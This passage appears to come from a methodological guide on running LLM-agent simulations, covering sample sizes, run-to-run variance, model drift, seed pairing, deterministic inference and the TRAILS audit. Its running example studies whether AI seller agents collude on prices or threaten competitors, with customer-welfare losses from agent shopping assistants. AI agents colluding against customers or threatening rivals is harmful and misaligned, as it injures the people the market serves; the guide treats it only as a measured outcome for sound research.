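The value of z_α depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The value of z_β depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For rates of 20% and 40%, the first factor is 2.8² ≈ 7.85, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the denominator is 0.2² = 0.04. The result is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.5, or about 80 runs per condition.

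| Collusion rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | Model calls for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | about 20 | 8,000 |
| 20% and 50% | about 36 | 14,000 |
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | 32,000 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 | 116,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Even so, 160 marketplace runs would take only a little over three hours at the speed Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang's deterministic mode.

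Thirty runs per condition is a common choice, but it is too few for this comparison. The 95% interval on the difference would be

± 1.96 × √(0.16/30 + 0.24/30) = ± 0.23

or 23 percentage points on either side. A true difference of 20 points would reach significance only about 40% of the time. When it did, the observed difference would have to be larger than about 23 points, so the significant results would all exaggerate the effect. If the researcher mistakenly treated the 2,400 asks in each condition as independent, the interval would shrink to ±2.5 points, and almost any chance difference between the two groups of runs could look like a discovery.

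A numerical outcome usually needs fewer runs than a yes-or-no one. If the average price has a standard deviation of $3 across runs, about 36 runs per condition are enough to detect a $2 difference with 80% power. The researcher needs an estimate of that standard deviation before starting, which published studies may provide.

### Published run-to-run spread

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, give an unusually complete account of how much a simulation varies between runs. They simulated 30 days of a technology forum modelled on v/technology, a section of Voat, a defunct website similar to Reddit. The agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an open model without the usual safety training, and had no memory of their own between actions. They ran the simulation 30 times with identical settings but a different seed each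 time (42 to 71), and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

| Measure | Simulation, mean (standard deviation) | 99% interval for the mean | Real forum, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 904 (46) | 880–927 | 733 (263) |
| Threads | 593 (32) | 577–610 | 569 (146) |
| Users | 610 (30) | 595–625 | 591 (170) |
| Average toxicity score | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.135–0.151 | 0.119 (0.020) |

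The interval for the mean is easy to misuse in a replication because it describes the average of many runs. If the counts are roughly normal, a single new run of the forum should produce between about 807 and 1,000 comments 95% of the time. A new run with 830 comments would therefore be ordinary, even though 830 is well below the interval's lower limit of 880. A replicator can make this calculation only if the original paper gives the standard deviation as well as the interval.

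Tomašević and colleagues describe the variation between runs as low, with standard deviations below 12% of the mean, which is true of the nine measures in their power analysis. Elsewhere in their results, the standard deviation was about 17% of the mean for the share of highly toxic posts and 29% for clustering, which measures how often two users who interact with the same person also interact with each other. A simulation can therefore be stable in its totals but much less stable in its network structure or its extremes, and safety researchers are often more interested in the extremes.

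The real forum's comment count varied more than five times as much across periods as the simulation's did across runs. The real periods covered different events and a changing membership, while the simulation's settings stayed fixed, so the difference isn't a fault in the replication. But the spread between runs can't be used to estimate how much a real community would vary.

Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that two distributions match. With 30 runs and 30 real periods, Tomašević and colleagues had 80% power at the 1% level only for differences of at least 0.91 standard deviations. Their power to detect the observed gap in the number of users was 2%, so they treat the overlaps as coarse agreement. The same caution applies when a laboratory repeats a marketplace study and finds no significant difference from the original rate. If one group finds collusion in 16 of 80 runs and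 another in 24 of 80, the confidence interval on the difference runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the underlying rates could be equal or could differ by more than 20 points.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is closer to the invented marketplace. It tests markets of 33 customers with 99 businesses and 100 customers with 300 businesses. An assistant agent acts for each customer, who wants one to three items from a business with certain amenities. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other purchase is worth nothing. The customer's gain is this value minus the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 from a suitable purchase and loses $18 on an unsuitable one. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses in a run.

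The study ran every experiment five times and reported means and standard deviations. In the larger restaurant market, it raised the number of search results each assistant received from 3 to 100. Welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. With five runs per condition and the same standard deviation in both, the 95% interval on a difference extends about 1.46 standard deviations either way. The 44% fall would exceed that margin even if the standard deviation were 30% of mean welfare, but the 4.3% fall would exceed it only if the standard deviation were below 3%.

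Five runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. For normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 times for 30 runs. A researcher who uses a five-run standard deviation to plan a larger study should allow for the true value being much larger.

Variation between runs is different from variation between agents within a run. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the agents' behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people. In a number-choosing game, for example, GPT-4 and human players favoured the same numbers, but GPT-4 chose the others much less often. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting variance alongside the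 mean, and limiting claims to broad collective patterns when agents vary too little. Adding runs can't fix this problem, because it only measures the behaviour of the overly similar agents more precisely. The problem matters most when the agents stand in for people. In a study of whether AI sellers collude, the sellers' similarity is part of the subject.

### Designs that allow for drift

The sample-size formula assumes that every run in a condition has the same chance of collusion. But a hosted model may change during the study, in which case the order of the runs matters as much as their number.

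Suppose the researcher does all 80 runs without remarks in March and all 80 with remarks in April. Suppose also that remarks have no effect, but that at the end of March the provider updates the model in a way that raises collusion by 15 percentage points in both conditions. She will observe about 20% collusion without remarks and 35% with them, and no analysis of these runs can separate the effect of the remarks from that of the update. If she alternates the two conditions throughout both months, half of each group comes before the update and half after, so both groups average about 27.5% and the false effect disappears.

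Strict alternation can still mislead if one condition always runs at a busier time of day. It is safer to group the runs in pairs, one from each condition, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. With more than two conditions, each group contains one run per condition, in random order.

A fixed baseline condition, repeated at regular intervals with exactly the same prompts, shows whether the market's behaviour is changing. It can detect only large changes, because whole runs are too expensive to repeat many times. If collusion in the baseline rose from 20% to 50%, ten baseline runs before the change and ten after would measure the rise only to within about 40 points. Repeated single prompts or a dedicated change detector will reveal a smaller change sooner, but only the baseline runs measure whether the change affected collusion. A baseline from an earlier study can't show this, so someone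 who wants to add a new condition to last year's marketplace should run the old condition again alongside it.

When a check finds a change, the researcher can use the recorded dates and model identifiers to separate the blocks run before it from those run after, and estimate the effect of remarks in each period. If the change came halfway through the 80 pairs, each period has 40 runs per condition and an interval of about ±20 points. She can average the two estimates if they are similar, but if they clearly differ, she has a separate result for each version of the model, and the average would not describe either version.

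Often the checks show only that the change happened between, say, Monday and Thursday. The simplest rule is to discard every block from those days, including both runs in each pair to keep the conditions balanced. If the change comes near the end, after 70 of the 80 pairs, it may be better to base the main result on those 70 and report the last ten separately. She should choose the rule before the study begins and publish the number of discarded runs.

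### Pairing runs by seed

If the researcher controls the sampler, she can give the two runs in a pair the same seeds. This works like testing two fertilisers on neighbouring plots, since whatever the pair has in common cancels out when she subtracts one result from the other. If both conditions have a variance of σ² and the paired results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference within a pair is

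2σ²(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of runs needed to a tenth. Klein and colleagues achieved reductions of about that size in some disease simulations, where each random number can keep the same role throughout a run.

In the marketplace, the two runs' prompts differ once a seller first reads a remark. The shared noise is then applied to different words, and by round 20 the two outcomes may be almost as unrelated as those of any other two runs.

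For collusion rates of 20% and 40%, a correlation of 0.5 between paired outcomes would reduce the number of pairs required from about 80 to 40. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce it only to 71. The researcher should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before relying on pairing to justify a smaller sample.

Pairing the runs by their starting state may help more. Giving both runs in a pair the same opening prices removes a cause of variation that may last longer than the shared noise. This also works with hosted models that don't accept a seed.

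### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that trying to make language models deterministic is misguided. A model defines a probability distribution over responses, and a single fixed output shows only one of them. They claim that deterministic evaluation underestimates what models can do, hides alternative lines of reasoning, and misses rare but dangerous responses.

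Repeated sampling can reveal rare behaviour in a simulation that greedy decoding can't, but only with enough runs. Suppose sellers threaten a competitor in 1% of runs at the temperature people normally use. Thirty runs have a 26% chance of including at least one threat, and it takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If 30 runs contain no threats, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

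Joshi and colleagues describe a less convincing experiment on language-understanding tests. They gave 17 models four tasks from the GLUE benchmark, along with reworded versions of the same questions. They compared one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, dividing each method's average accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. The vote had the higher ratio for almost every model and task. Claude's ratios were between 0.85 and 0.91 with the vote and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding.

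The experiment compares one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten answers, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from randomness and how much from voting. The ratio can also favour a worse method. If greedy decoding scores 90% on the original questions and 72% on the reworded ones, its ratio is 0.80. A method that scores 80% and 70% is less accurate on both but has a ratio of 0.875. A majority vote, like a greedy answer, gives only the most common response, so the experiment provides little information about rare ones.

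A larger difficulty is that the experiment tests greedy decoding, whereas the kernels that Joshi and colleagues criticise make the arithmetic repeatable, with or without greedy decoding. On a server with batch-invariant kernels, a researcher can sample ten answers with ten recorded seeds, take the vote, and get the same ten answers again next week. She can do 80 marketplace runs in the same way, and each will be repeatable even though the runs differ from one another as much as the temperature allows.

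Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numerical noise, which is a good reason to use such a server. Repeating a temperature-0 run on an ordinary server doesn't measure that uncertainty. If a seller gives $94 a probability of 0.6 and $95 a probability of 0.4, sampling at temperature 1 produces $95 in 40% of cases, but greedy decoding almost never does. Differences between greedy runs depend on the server's load and the number of near-ties.

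The usual reply to Joshi and colleagues is that researchers should use determinism for debugging and repeated sampling to support general claims. They largely accept this, since they call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing and object mainly to making determinism the norm. The reply holds up well for debugging. If agents collude in run 17 of 80, a researcher with a deterministic server can repeat that run with extra logging and watch the agreement form again. Without such a server, she can replay the recorded text but may be unable to recover the model's probabilities.

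Regression testing, which checks that a correction has removed a fault, needs many runs. If sellers collude in a run with seed 17, and a researcher adds a warning to their instructions and reruns the seed without seeing collusion, she knows only that the edit changed this run. If collusion occurs in 20% of runs, an irrelevant edit that changed the run's trajectory would appear to work about 80% of the time.

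### Auditing design choices with TRAILS

Repeating a simulation with new seeds measures only the variation that the seeds cause. In shorter, ten-day runs, Tomašević and colleagues found that giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%, while changing the temperature to 0.3 or 0.9 had little clear effect. A narrow interval from 30 runs with one persona design would not show how much toxicity depends on that design.

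Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a checklist for such design choices. Its two parts are TRAILS-D, which covers changes to the simulation itself, and TRAILS-R, which covers changes in how the program presents the same simulation to the model.

| Part | What to vary | Example in the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| TRAILS-D, agents | Model, persona, beliefs and goals, memory | Sellers remember three rounds instead of all of them |
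| TRAILS-D, interaction | Who acts when and sees what, interventions | Sellers write one after another instead of at the same time |
| TRAILS-D, system | Institutions or network, number and mix of agents | Six sellers instead of four |
| TRAILS-R | Format, order of instructions, wording, presentation of the history, sequence of turns | Past trades appear as a table instead of sentences |

No study can test everything on the list, and Ye and colleagues recommend matching the extent of the audit to the kind of claim. An exploratory study that suggests a hypothesis needs only modest checks, a claim about why something happens needs more, and a claim that supports a policy needs the most. They advise choosing changes relevant to the claimed mechanism, testing a meaningful range of each, and using several model families before generalising about language-model agents. The last point follows from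 their Prisoner's Dilemma results, in which the effect of persona format differed greatly between models.

The results go on a reporting form called the Social Simulation Audit Card, which has five steps. In the marketplace they might look like this:

1. State the claim: sellers collude more often when they can read one another's remarks.
2. List the changes to test, and decide whether each is relevant to the claim. The number of sellers is a real feature of markets. The layout of the trade history is a detail of the program.
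3. Before seeing any results, fix the models, the number of runs and the criterion for success, for example that remarks raise collusion by at least 10 points in every version.
4. Report the size of each effect with its uncertainty, as well as its statistical significance.
5. Classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

Whether a claim is scope-limited or implementation-sensitive depends on the second step. If remarks raise collusion among four sellers but not among six, the claim holds within a narrower scope. If remarks raise collusion only when past trades appear in a table, the result may come from the program rather than the market.

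Ye and colleagues illustrate the card with a simulated social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on AI regulation. When they made connections between like-minded agents slightly more common, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. They therefore call the claim that echo chambers form "scope-limited". Doubling the number of posts in each agent's feed from 5 to 10 raised the share from 54% to 57%. Changing how many rounds the agents remembered made no significant difference, but Ye and colleagues decline to call the claim robust on that basis, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none.

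The card's weak point is the judgment about relevance. Ye and colleagues label feed size irrelevant to the claim, yet anyone who studies recommendation systems would regard it as a central feature of a social network. If that label changed, Ye and colleagues would need to interpret the same data differently. Writing down the reason for each label before the runs start at least lets readers disagree with it.

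The other difficulty is the number of runs needed. To check whether the effect of remarks depends on the layout of the trade history, the researcher needs four groups of runs, with and without remarks in each of two layouts. Even with 80 runs in each group, the interval on the difference between the two effects is about ±20 points. She could discover that showing the history as a table reverses the effect, but she could not confirm that the layout makes little difference. Testing many changes also produces false positives. At the 5% level, 20 tests of changes that have no effect will give one significant result on average, and Ye and colleagues did not adjust their p-values for this.

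### What a simulation paper should report

Ye and colleagues ask authors to state what kind of claim a simulation supports, which changes they tested, which results were stable or sensitive, and what they left untested. Someone who wants to repeat the comparison needs some further details. A reasonable minimum is:

- the claim, and the exact rule that decides whether a run counts as an instance of the outcome
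- the number of complete runs per condition, the reason for that number, and every excluded run with the reason for its exclusion
- the result of each run, or at least the rate or mean, the standard deviation between runs and a confidence interval
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the seeds, and whether any run reused cached responses
- the model identifiers that the provider returned and the dates of the runs, or, for downloaded weights, their hashes, the inference software and the hardware
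- the order of the conditions in time, the checks for model changes, and the rule for handling a change
- the complete prompts with their original formatting, the memory rules, and the order in which agents act
- the design choices and models that the authors varied, the effect of each, and the important ones they did not vary
- the logs of the runs, or a statement of why the authors can't release them
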